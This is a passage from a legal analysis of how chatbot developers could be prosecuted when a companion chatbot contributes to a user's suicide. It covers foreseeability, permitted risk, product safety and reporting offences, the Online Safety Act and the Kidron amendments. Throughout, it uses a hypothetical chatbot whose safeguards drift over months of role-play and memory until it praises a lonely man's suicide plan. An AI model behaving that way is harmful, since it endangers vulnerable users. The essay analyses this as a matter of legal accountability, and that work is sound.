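A grand jury indicted the company and four of its officers and employees for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. The state's highest court dismissed all the charges. It accepted that the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk of explosion", but held that they were not guilty unless the "triggering cause" was also foreseeable. Experts could only guess at that cause. It might have been a spark from a machine breaking up, or liquid oxygen that had formed on the cold metal, and there was no evidence that anyone could have foreseen the liquid oxygen. The prosecutor argued that the trigger did not matter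 and that the company would be guilty even if lightning had set off the explosion. The court rejected this argument because the judges thought it would make companies guarantors of safety.

In *People v. Kibbe*, robbers left a drunk man without his shoes or glasses beside an unlit road in freezing weather, and a passing driver ran him over. The robbers were guilty of murder because a reasonable person could have foreseen that a car might hit him. The court suggested that they would not have been guilty if an aeroplane making an emergency landing had killed him.

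New York courts have continued to demand a good deal of proof. In *People v Roth*, which concerned a later explosion, a fire investigator was 99.9 per cent certain that the victim's high-pressure washer had caused it. The majority still called the cause speculative, according to the dissent reproduced in Cetient's *People v Roth*.

Other courts have been less strict. After a fire killed 492 people at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston in 1942, a jury convicted its owner, Barnett Welansky, of manslaughter because locked and hidden exits had trapped customers. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction in 1944 without requiring proof of how the fire had started. The Model Penal Code also emphasizes the kind of harm. If the actual result differs from the one the defendant should have expected, the injury must still be of the same kind, and the way it happened must not be too remote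 or accidental.

### How the description changes the answer

Suppose experts replay the lonely man's conversations and conclude that three things together led the chatbot to praise his plan: it had been playing a devoted friend for months, its memory notes repeatedly mentioned his despair, and its safeguards had weakened. Whether the developer could have foreseen this depends on how the lawyers describe what happened.

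| Description | Could a competent developer have foreseen it? | Likely result under *Warner-Lambert* |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot may harm someone | Yes, always | Not guilty, because this is only a general risk, like the dust |
| The chatbot may encourage a suicidal user | Yes, at least since the first reported cases | Arguable |
| It may do so late in a long conversation, after responding well at the start | Yes, if its own tests or another developer's warning had revealed the problem | The prosecutor's best case |
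| Role-play and memory notes will combine in the fifth month to make it praise his plan | Almost certainly not | Not guilty |

Under the last description, no developer could be guilty of a death caused by emergent behaviour, because nobody can predict exactly how the death will come about. *Kibbe* shows that even New York does not require that much detail, since the robbers did not have to foresee which driver would come along, or when. A prosecutor would also argue that the "triggering cause" was the reply itself. The chat log records the reply word for word, whereas the spark in the factory was a matter of speculation. On this view, a developer does not need to understand drift and memory to be at fault, just as a factory manager does not need to understand the chemistry of the dust. The defence would answer that the chatbot had given this man safe replies many times, and that only the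 combination of drift and memory explains why it stopped.

A sensible way to choose between descriptions is to look at the precaution the developer left out. If that precaution would have prevented the death however it came about, the developer needed to foresee only the danger the precaution guards against. An exhaust system would have made the gum factory safer whether the first spark came from a broken gear or from liquid oxygen. Software that reliably stops a chatbot from approving of a suicide plan works whether the approval would have come from drift, memory or role-play.

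The way the harm came about should matter when it bypassed a precaution that a competent developer would have thought sufficient. For example, a developer might find in tests that its chatbot fails after 150 turns, and so end every conversation at 50. It later adds stored memory, which carries the mood of each conversation into the next, and the chatbot fails anyway. If a competent developer could not have known that memory would make the limit ineffective, the company has a good defence, even though it knew that chatbots can encourage suicide.

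This approach would probably have sent *Warner-Lambert* to trial, so a New York judge could not adopt it in full. But the New York rule is awkward for AI, because the less anyone understands why a model fails, the harder it is to convict the people who released it.

### Permitted risk

Continental lawyers approach unpredictable products through the idea of permitted risk. The legal scholars Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend applied it to self-driving cars in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). They begin by arguing that unpredictability does not excuse developers, because anyone who releases a machine that acts unpredictably can foresee that it may hurt someone, even if not how. This is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap Krook describes, in which the developer escapes blame because it could not predict what the machine would do.

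Gless, Silverman and Weigend limit their argument because it could otherwise make developers criminally responsible for nearly everything their products do. Society permits some dangerous activities, such as driving, because it values the benefits. Someone who takes all reasonable precautions during such an activity is not guilty if the remaining risk kills a person. Gless, Silverman and Weigend would punish the operators of self-driving cars for negligence only if the operators failed to take reasonable measures to control the danger.

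English and American jurors can reach similar results by asking what was reasonable or whether a risk was justified. The idea of permission is useful because it also raises the question of who gave it. Legislatures permit driving on detailed conditions, including speed limits, crash standards and licences. No legislature has decided how often a chatbot may encourage suicide, so a developer that claimed permission would largely be relying on its own opinion of what society should tolerate.

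Permission also ends when a maker learns that its product is hurting people. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported serious breathing problems. Scientists never identified the harmful ingredient, but the evidence excluded other explanations, so the court found that the spray had caused the illnesses. By the same reasoning, managers who kept a chatbot running after reports of deaths could be guilty even if no expert worked out how role-play, memory and drift had combined to cause them.

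## Charging a product safety offence instead

Prosecutors can avoid most of these disputes by charging an offence of creating or hiding a danger. The death is then evidence of the danger, and the prosecutor may not have to prove that any manager foresaw it. Such charges have succeeded where homicide charges failed, as in the cases against SabreTech and the NHS trust that had cared for Alice Figueiredo. Just Security's guide leaves out strict liability, so its forecast that developers run a low risk does not cover such offences.

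Some product safety laws punish a company for exposing people to danger unless it took enough care. American food and drug law also punishes the executives responsible for a violation, and other statutes punish failing to disclose a danger.

| Law | What the prosecutor must prove | Main defence | Maximum penalty | Does it reach a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 3 (Britain) | The business exposed members of the public to a real risk | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | Unlimited fine; two years in prison for individuals | Possibly, if the developer runs it from Britain |
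| General Product Safety Regulations 2005 (Britain) | The company supplied an unsafe consumer product | It took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence | 12 months in prison and a £20,000 fine in the Crown Court | Doubtful |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (US) | A product broke the Act, and the executive had the power to prevent it | The executive was powerless | One year in prison for a first offence without intent to defraud | Only if it is a medical device |
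| Consumer Product Safety Act (US) | The defendant knowingly and wilfully failed to report a danger | No special defence | Five years in prison | Doubtful |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | The company gave false safety information or withheld it | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | Five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured | No |

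### Exposing the public to a risk

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its business does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. Breaching that duty is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

In the leading case, Shaun Riley died in 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving on a building site tipped over and buried him in soil. Nobody saw the accident and investigators never established its precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*, although they found that he had received no training and was not wearing a seat belt. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld the convictions. It held that the prosecutor had to prove only that the employer had exposed someone to a risk, without identifying what the employer had done wrong. The employer then had to prove, on the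 balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more.

The later case of *R. v EGS Ltd* (2009) removed two more obstacles for prosecutors. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the electrical parts, because he thought that the risk was unforeseeable and that nothing proved a link between the company's work and the accident. The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling. A prosecutor must prove that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, but does not have to prove that it was foreseeable or that the company caused the accident.

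In the lonely man's case, a prosecutor could use the chat log and the experts' replays to prove that the service exposed suicidal users to encouragement to kill themselves. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the final reply caused his death. The death alone would prove little, since suicide has many causes, and Lord Hope warned in *Chargot* that a prosecutor may have to show how the business put a member of the public at risk. He also approved an earlier decision quashing the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil fell from a playground step. The court in that case quashed the conviction because the school had not exposed the child to a real risk.

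Foreseeability can still matter to the defence. As CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains, the Court of Appeal held in *HTM* that it can affect what was reasonably practicable. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have guarded against behaviour that nobody expected, but it would have to prove this. So although *Rose* probably protects Carl from a manslaughter conviction, his company would have to explain to a jury why it could not reasonably have tested long conversations, which would be hard if its competitors already did.

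The charge is weakest on territory. Corporate manslaughter depends on where the victim suffered the harm, but the 1974 Act has no such rule, and a Californian developer would argue that it conducts its business in California. A developer that runs its chatbot from London could not make that argument. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may also be reluctant to act. According to its *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* (2025), HSE generally gives section 3 less priority outside core areas such as construction and nuclear power, though it will consider investigating elsewhere if the risk is high or justice requires it. Its published approach to AI concentrates on workplaces. But the Crown Prosecution Service can bring the charge itself.

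The sentencing guideline for health and safety offences sets fines of up to £10 million for a large company, and judges can exceed that for a very large one.

### Supplying an unsafe product

*The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* forbid producers from supplying unsafe consumer products. A safe product presents no risk, or only the minimum risk compatible with its use, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use including duration". The word "duration" helps a prosecutor in a case about drift. If a developer's usage data show that thousands of people write to its chatbot every night for months, the chatbot has to be safe for them too. The regulations also take into account the groups most at risk. A warning does not excuse an unsafe product, so a line in the terms of use telling people not to rely on the chatbot would not be enough.

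Producers also have duties after release. Where it is reasonable, they must test samples of what they have sold and investigate complaints, and failing to do so is an offence. They must also notify the authorities as soon as they know that a product is dangerous. A producer that fails to notify them commits an offence if it knew or ought to have known of the danger. Negligence is therefore enough for this offence, even if nobody is injured, but the penalty is low.

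The company escapes conviction if it shows that it "took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence". It can rely on another company's information only if that was reasonable, given what it did to check the information and whether it had reason to doubt it (*The General Product Safety Regulations 2005*, regulation 29). The owner of a companion app built on another developer's model could hardly cite the model's system card as proof of diligence if the card reported that the model failed in many long conversations about suicide.

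It is less clear whom to charge. When the manufacturer is abroad, the "producer" is usually its local representative or the importer, and a chatbot used over the internet may have no importer. The definition of "producer" also covers other professionals in the supply chain whose work affects a product's safety, and these may include the developer.

### Whether software is a product

The 2005 regulations do not mention software, and they define a product circularly, as "a product" that consumers are likely to use. They cover free products and products supplied as part of a service, but not equipment that a service provider uses to serve consumers. A prosecutor would argue that the app on the lonely man's phone is a product. The defence would answer that the app only displays text, while the model that generates the text runs on the developer's own computers and is therefore the developer's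 equipment. No reported British case appears to settle this, and with the law so uncertain, the developer would probably win.

Newer laws have not closed the gap. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets British ministers write new safety rules and create offences. It defines a product as a tangible item, though the rules can also cover the software inside one. Ministers could therefore use the Act to regulate a talking teddy bear, but probably not a website chatbot that runs the same model. They are still reviewing the system, and HSE says the review includes the regulation of AI.

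Northern Ireland has had different rules since 13 December 2024, when the EU's General Product Safety Regulation replaced the 2005 regulations there, according to the government's *General product safety regulations* guidance. The EU regulation applies to any "item" for consumers and mentions the risks that digitally connected products pose to mental health. Under it, assessors must consider a product's ability to learn and evolve. This language suits a chatbot better than the 2005 wording, but it does not explicitly include software on its own as an item. EU countries set their own penalties.

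The EU's new product liability directive does name software as a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it is a civil law under which injured people claim compensation, so nobody can be prosecuted for breaking it. Defence lawyers may even use it to argue that legislators name software when they intend to include it, and that an older criminal law without the word should not be stretched to cover it. Britain also has strict civil liability for defective products, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) distinguishes from the criminal rules.

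In May 2025, in Megan Garcia's civil suit in the United States, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI app to go ahead, but not claims over the ideas or expressions in it. On that approach, a missing age check is a product defect. A reply praising suicide is harder to classify, because it is an expression that the app's design made more likely.

Section 6 of the 1974 Act imposes duties on those who design or supply articles for use at work, including a duty to test them. British ministers accept that this section applies to AI software, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. A chatbot sold to an employer for its staff could be covered, but the lonely man's companion chatbot was not for use at work.

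### Executives responsible for a violation

American food and drug law lets prosecutors convict an executive without proving that the executive knew of any wrongdoing. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to sell food, drugs or medical devices that are contaminated, mislabelled or otherwise in breach of its rules. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's general manager over shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs, though prosecutors had not proved that he knew about them. The Court thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves than on a helpless public.

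John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a national food chain whose Baltimore warehouse had rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He conceded that sanitation was something he was "responsible for in the entire operation of the company", but said he had delegated it to employees he trusted. He had also received a letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the warehouse. A majority of the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Executives have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. An executive can raise the defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

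Park paid a fine of $250, but later defendants have gone to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, executives of an Iowa egg company, to three months each after a salmonella outbreak. Both had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not allege that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

For chatbots, this rule would remove the problem of the tester and the product lead who each knew half of the danger. The executive in charge could be guilty even if neither had told her anything. But the rule applies only if the chatbot is a medical device, here meaning a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Whether it is one depends partly on how the company describes it. The FDA distinguishes between software that is not a device, low-risk functions it chooses not to police, and devices it must review before sale. The law firm Venable (2025) reports that the FDA had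 not approved any generative AI tool for mental health by December 2025, and that wellness apps offering motivational tips are not devices.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that chatbots regularly serve as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words such as "companionship" to avoid regulation. This is a good argument for changing the rules, since a suicidal user is in the same danger under either label, but it is a weaker basis for convicting someone under the present rules, which depend on intended use. OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning shows that people turn to ChatGPT in a crisis, but not that OpenAI offers it as a treatment.

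The most likely defendant is therefore an executive who sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression without FDA authorisation. The prosecutor would not need to prove that the chatbot gave a harmful reply, because selling the unauthorised device is the offence. The FDA does not seem eager to classify more products as medical devices. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and software that supports medical decisions (Boubker, 2026, in *Digital Health Policy*).

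### Silence about a known danger

In June 2025 Simon Chu and Charley Loh became the first people sentenced to prison for failing to report a dangerous consumer product. The two Californian executives ran Gree USA, which sold Chinese-made dehumidifiers that could catch fire. According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*, they had multiple reports of the danger by September 2012 and knew that they had to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately. They did not tell it for at least six months, and they kept selling the dehumidifiers. Arnold & Porter's *Benchmark Product Safety Case* (2025) notes that the indictment alleged they did not want to pay for a recall.

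A jury convicted both men in November 2023 of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States. Chu received 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh received 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Gree USA had already pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine, part of a $91 million settlement with the wider Gree group. Both men appealed their convictions and sentences, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). No Ninth Circuit ruling is publicly known as of early December 2026.

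The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's rules give the company 24 hours to report after an investigation that should normally take no more than ten working days. The criminal offence still requires proof of fault, which is that the defendant knowingly and wilfully failed to report. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Chu or Loh expected a particular fire.

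If the Act covered chatbots, internal test reports would be strong evidence against a developer that withheld them. Suppose executives read that one in ten long conversations with suicidal users ended with the chatbot encouraging suicide, understood that they had to report it, and told nobody. The prosecutor could prove the offence from dated documents, without having to show that anyone died or replay a conversation.

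The Act probably does not cover chatbots. It defines a consumer product as an "article", and the Commission has historically regulated physical goods such as toys and heaters. The definition also excludes medical devices, so it would not cover a therapy chatbot that the FDA regulates as one. Even if a court held that a chatbot is an article, the first developer charged could say it honestly believed the Act did not apply to software. That would be a strong defence against an allegation of wilfulness, and Chu and Loh could not have used it.

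### The Automated Vehicles Act model

Britain already has a reporting offence for one kind of autonomous software. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, companies responsible for self-driving vehicles must give the government safety information. Section 24 makes it an offence to give false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold required information. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

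Section 25 creates a more serious offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove the section 24 offence and three further facts:

- the missing or corrected information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident;
- a self-driving vehicle was then involved in an incident of that kind;
- someone died or suffered serious injury as a result.

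The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone foresaw the incident, or that the lie caused it. The company can escape the more serious charge by proving that the lie no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the incident.

The Act also covers cases where responsibility is spread across a company. The rules can require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the section 24 offence, that person commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is also guilty. These sections were not in force when the Act passed in May 2024, and the government has been aiming to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

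A similar law for chatbots would suit the lonely man's case well. If the developer had sent a regulator its clean results from 20-turn conversations but withheld its alarming results from 200-turn ones, the withheld results would have disclosed a heightened risk of exactly what happened to him. The jury would not need to understand drift or decide what a manager had in mind when he approved the release. It would still have to be sure that the conversation led to the man's death, which is harder to prove than the cause of a death in a car crash.

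Such an offence works only where a company must give a regulator safety information. California's and New York's reporting laws for frontier developers rely on civil penalties and mostly concern catastrophes. The offence also punishes a company only for lying to the regulator or withholding information. A developer that reported every bad result and released the chatbot anyway would commit no offence, so the regulator would need the power to stop the release.

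### What counts as a defect when replies vary

When a factory produces a bad batch of brakes, an engineer can compare a faulty brake with a good one. But chatbot users normally all get the same model, and the same weights produce both terrible and helpful replies, so a single bad reply is poor proof of a defect. Similarly, experts at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025 said that replies that vary by chance and context challenge the usual way of evaluating devices, and they called for continuous monitoring, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025).

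A better approach is to treat the defect as a failure rate under stated conditions of use. The choice of conditions can decide the case. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, including 10,000 long ones with suicidal users. It encourages suicide in 5 per cent of those long conversations and in one in a million of the others. Its failure rate across all conversations is then only about 0.005 per cent.

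| Conversations | Number a week | Harmful ones | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with suicidal users | 10,000 | 500 | 1 in 20 |
| All others | 9,990,000 | About 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All together | 10,000,000 | About 510 | About 1 in 20,000 |

The defence would cite the last row and the prosecutor the first. The British regulations favour the prosecutor, because they refer to foreseeable use, its duration and the groups most at risk. A product that seriously harms only one group of users is still dangerous.

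Someone must still decide what failure rate is too high. Aquilina and colleagues found large differences between models, but these can't settle the question alone, because under the 2005 regulations the existence of a safer product is not in itself a reason to call another one dangerous. Comparing products would be more useful against the developer's defence, since a company whose model failed ten times as often as its competitors' would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

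The developer may also claim that each bad conversation was an isolated event. The duty to notify the British authorities does not apply to "isolated circumstances or products", which fits a single strange reply that nobody can reproduce, but not a failure that recurs in one of every 20 replays. Much of this argument does not arise under laws that refer to a risk, such as section 3 of the 1974 Act. The American duty to report an unreasonable risk of death also applies whether or not anyone can identify a defect.

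### Punishing careful companies

Many criminal lawyers object to these offences because they can punish a company that did nothing wrong. The objection is serious for chatbots, since no amount of testing reduces the failure rate to zero. A developer could hire the best testers, follow their advice and still supply a product that one day encourages a suicide. Justice Frank Murphy made a similar point in his *Dotterweich* dissent, arguing that guilt should be personal and that nobody had proved the manager was personally at fault. The majority relied partly on prosecutors' good sense, which gives little protection to an executive whom a prosecutor has decided to charge.

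The due diligence defence is a better answer. Two developers' chatbots could fail equally often even though one developer ran 3,000 long conversations before release, fixed what it found and watched for complaints afterwards, while the other stopped every test at 20 turns to save money. Only the second developer should be convicted. With this defence, the offence is in effect one of negligence in which the company has to prove that it was careful.

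Even with the burden reversed, a careful developer with poor records could be convicted, because the company loses if the evidence of care is evenly balanced. That seems tolerable when the defendant is a company and the penalty is a fine, because the company knows what it tested and can keep the records. It is harder to accept when an individual may go to prison. *Park* allows only the narrower defence that the defendant was powerless to prevent the violation, so it remains the most open to Murphy's objection.

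The defence can also be too generous. A developer might blame a reviewer who ignored a flag, as Tesco blamed its shop manager in *Nattrass*, and would deserve to succeed if its training and supervision were good. It could not blame its senior managers in the same way for deciding to skip long tests.

These offences are clearly better than manslaughter in one respect, because ignorance does not help the defendant as it does under *Rose*. The company has to prove its own diligence, and if it never looked for risks, it has no evidence of diligence to put before a jury.

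## Charging breach of a duty of care or a chatbot-specific offence

Product safety offences would suit a case like the lonely man's, but few clearly cover online chatbots. Some legislators want a regulator to supervise how chatbot companies manage risk, and others have proposed new crimes for people who make or run chatbots. The wording of the fault element mostly determines whether either kind of law covers behaviour that nobody planned.

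### How the Online Safety Act works

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 holds internet companies responsible for managing risks, not for each harmful message. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, explains that it covers search services and services on which users share content, if they have links with the UK. The regulator is Ofcom, which also oversees broadcasting. A company covered by the Act has four main obligations:

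1. **Assess the risks.** The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", and the company must assess the effect of any significant design change before making it. Adding stored memory to a companion chatbot would almost certainly count.
2. **Keep written records** of the assessments and of the safety measures it takes.
3. **Take proportionate measures.** Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, and the Act treats a company that adopts them as having done its duty.
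4. **Answer the regulator.** Ofcom can demand documents, interview staff and commission an outside expert's report.

A company that assesses risks badly or leaves out a reasonable safeguard commits no crime, but Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and order it to fix the failure. The crimes mostly concern defying or misleading Ofcom. A company commits an offence if it ignores a demand for information, destroys what Ofcom has asked for, or knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer. A senior manager named as responsible for the answer is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. Disobeying an Ofcom decision without a reasonable excuse is a crime only for certain decisions, chiefly those about protecting children. These offences carry up to two years in prison. The Crime and Policing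 Act 2026 followed the same pattern by setting a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images and making those who fail to comply personally criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

Like the Automated Vehicles Act, these offences would let a prosecutor charge a developer that knowingly hid alarming test results from Ofcom, without having to explain drift or prove what caused a death. They would not apply to a developer that handed over all its results but changed nothing. If Ofcom then ordered that developer to repair the chatbot, refusing would be a crime only for certain kinds of order. Refusing an order to protect adults like the lonely man would normally lead to a fine or an injunction instead.

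The Act calls its main obligations "duties of care", but a prosecutor charging corporate manslaughter must instead rely on a duty owed under the law of negligence. A breach of the Act's duties could still help to prove how far the company fell below a proper standard.

The regime also depends on an active regulator. Smith (2026) writes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that "no-one is happy" three years after the Act passed. Its supporters call Ofcom slow and timid, while its critics complain that its scope is unclear and that companies remove too much lawful content. Ofcom replies that it has to consult, gather evidence and hear from companies before it acts. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. This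 is discouraging, though nine months is a short time in which to judge the duties.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act covers some chatbots because they search the internet or let users share content. According to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the British culture department (DCMS), it does not cover a standalone chatbot that generates its own replies, does not search the live internet and does not let users share those replies. If the lonely man's companion app worked like that, its developer would owe him no duty under the Act.

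This boundary has little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. A developer could bring its chatbot within the Act by adding a search function, without making it any more dangerous to a lonely user. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the duties cover every private reply or only the search results and shared content. The boundary limited Ofcom in 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

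### Offences written for chatbot makers

Several legislatures have considered laws aimed at chatbots or AI systems more generally. The third column of the table shows how each wording would apply to an unplanned harmful reply in the fifth month of conversation, assuming the law covers the user.

| Law or proposal | Fault wording | Would the unplanned reply satisfy it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
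| Kidron amendments (UK) | None stated | Yes, if courts read the words literally | Approved by the Lords and rejected by the Commons in 2026 |
| GUARD Act (US) | "Knowing or with reckless disregard" | Only if someone at the company was already aware of the problem | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | "Knowingly" training AI to encourage suicide | Almost never | Enacted only as a study |
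| Tennessee SB 1815 | Responsibility placed on the system's owner | Possibly, if owning the system was enough | Not enacted |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Intentional or negligent failure to adopt safety measures | Yes, if a missing measure created the danger | Authorises the government to create the offence |
| California SB 243 | Civil duty with no required state of mind | Only if the operator lacked a proper protocol | In force since January 2026 |

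### The Kidron amendments

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed the British offences as amendments to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. One amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, dealt with terrorism, violence and threats to public safety. It would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to do any of the following:

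- create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces the listed content, such as tactics for "real world violence";
- create, supply or make available a chatbot without a risk assessment for such content;
- identify a risk of such content and fail to take steps to reduce or manage it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the amendments covered more content when the user was under 18, including encouragement of suicide and self-harm. They would therefore have covered a British case like that of Adam Raine, who was 16, or one in which a chatbot helped plan a shooting. They would probably not have covered the lonely man's case, because he was an adult who threatened nobody else.

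The offence of supplying a chatbot that produces listed content is drafted without a fault element. Read literally, it would apply to almost every chatbot, because even a careful developer's model will occasionally produce such content. The developer could avoid committing the offence only by closing the service, and would otherwise have to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

English judges might not have read the amendment literally. They presume that Parliament intends a serious crime to require a guilty mind unless it clearly provides otherwise, and in *B v DPP* (2000) the House of Lords applied that presumption to a sexual offence whose wording was silent on the point. The amendment was silent too, so the first trial court would have had to decide its most important question, whether the developer needed a guilty mind. The maximum sentence of five years in prison would have strengthened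 the presumption. If the court had required the developer to know that its chatbot produced such content, a failure late in a conversation would have counted only after somebody had discovered it.

The requirement for a risk assessment is better suited to unplanned behaviour. Carl, the manager who never thought about long conversations, would have no excuse if nobody had assessed his chatbot. But Anna, who stopped every test at 20 turns to avoid bad news, could say that her company had assessed the chatbot, since the amendment did not require the assessment to be adequate. Requiring a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, as the Online Safety Act does, would have closed that loophole, because a test limited to 20 turns is hardly sufficient for a product that people use every night for months.

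The last of the three offences applies only to a risk that the company has identified, so it requires someone there to be aware of the risk. On its own, it would give companies an incentive not to look for risks, but the duty to assess removes most of that incentive. Its weakness is that it does not specify how much a company must do about a known risk, so a developer that changed one sentence of the system prompt could claim to have taken steps.

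### The arguments in Parliament

The Lords approved the amendments on 18 March 2026. Kidron argued that a family whose child has been harmed by a chatbot has nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person they can pursue. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots would help users plan shootings. The tests support her claim that the danger exists, but they do not show whether a criminal offence is the best way to reduce it.

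Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison: the engineer who developed the chatbot, the employee who published it, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. Parallel Parliament records that he also asked whether Apple would be guilty if its App Store listed the chatbot. His questions expose a flaw in the drafting, because an engineer who wrote one component has arguably helped to "create" a chatbot even if she had no say over its release. Parliament could have fixed this by limiting the offences to the company that provides the chatbot and the managers who control it.

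The House of Commons rejected the amendments on 14 April. Sarah Jones, the minister responsible, argued that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law. According to Parallel Parliament, she added that rules under the Online Safety Act could apply to companies abroad, and that the government's approach would also cover image generators and AI toys, which the amendments would miss.

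The point about foreign companies is persuasive in practice. Fining a Californian company is easier than extraditing its engineers, and Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses to block a service. The point is less persuasive in law, since Parliament can create offences that cover conduct abroad. The Corporate Manslaughter Act already applies to foreign companies when the victim is fatally harmed in Britain.

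The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage objected that the government's plan concentrated on taking down illegal content after it appeared. She said nobody designs aircraft rules by waiting for a crash before thinking about safety features. Her comparison suits chatbots well, because a private reply has usually reached the user before anyone could take it down. But it is partly an argument for better regulation, since aviation safety depends heavily on inspection and approval before flight as well as on prosecution.

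When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called Kidron's proposals "strict offences" and complained that the government had dropped senior managers' liability. According to Parallel Parliament, he added that the government would do nothing about designs that foster emotional dependence without producing illegal content. A developer could therefore comply with the new rules while still rewarding its chatbot for the affectionate agreement that shaped the lonely man's conversations.

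### What Parliament enacted instead

Law firms have published conflicting accounts of the outcome. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports that the Act creates an offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, and Clyde & Co reports the same. RPC wrote in June 2026 that the amendments were still on their way to the Commons, although the Commons had rejected them in April and the bill had become law on 29 April.

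Neither account matches the Crime and Policing Act 2026 as enacted. The Act has new offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse images. For chatbots more generally, it contains the government's alternative to Kidron's offences. Section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain crimes. Section 249 requires them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations first.

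Lawyers call a power to rewrite an Act of Parliament by regulations a Henry VIII power, after the king's preference for ruling by proclamation. Lord Davies called this one "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to shape the original Act, also thinks it very broad. She told Tech Policy Press that it amounts to "a third of the Online Safety Act" (*UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*). Both Houses must approve any regulations, but they normally cannot amend them.

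Ministers can use the power to give AI services the same duties to assess and reduce risk that search engines and social networks have. They can also extend Ofcom's powers to demand information and impose fines, and apply the rules to services based abroad. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS expects to lay regulations later that year. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* notes that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers further powers.

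A prosecutor therefore cannot yet charge the developer of a standalone chatbot with breaking any of these rules. Regulations made in 2027 could not make earlier conduct criminal.

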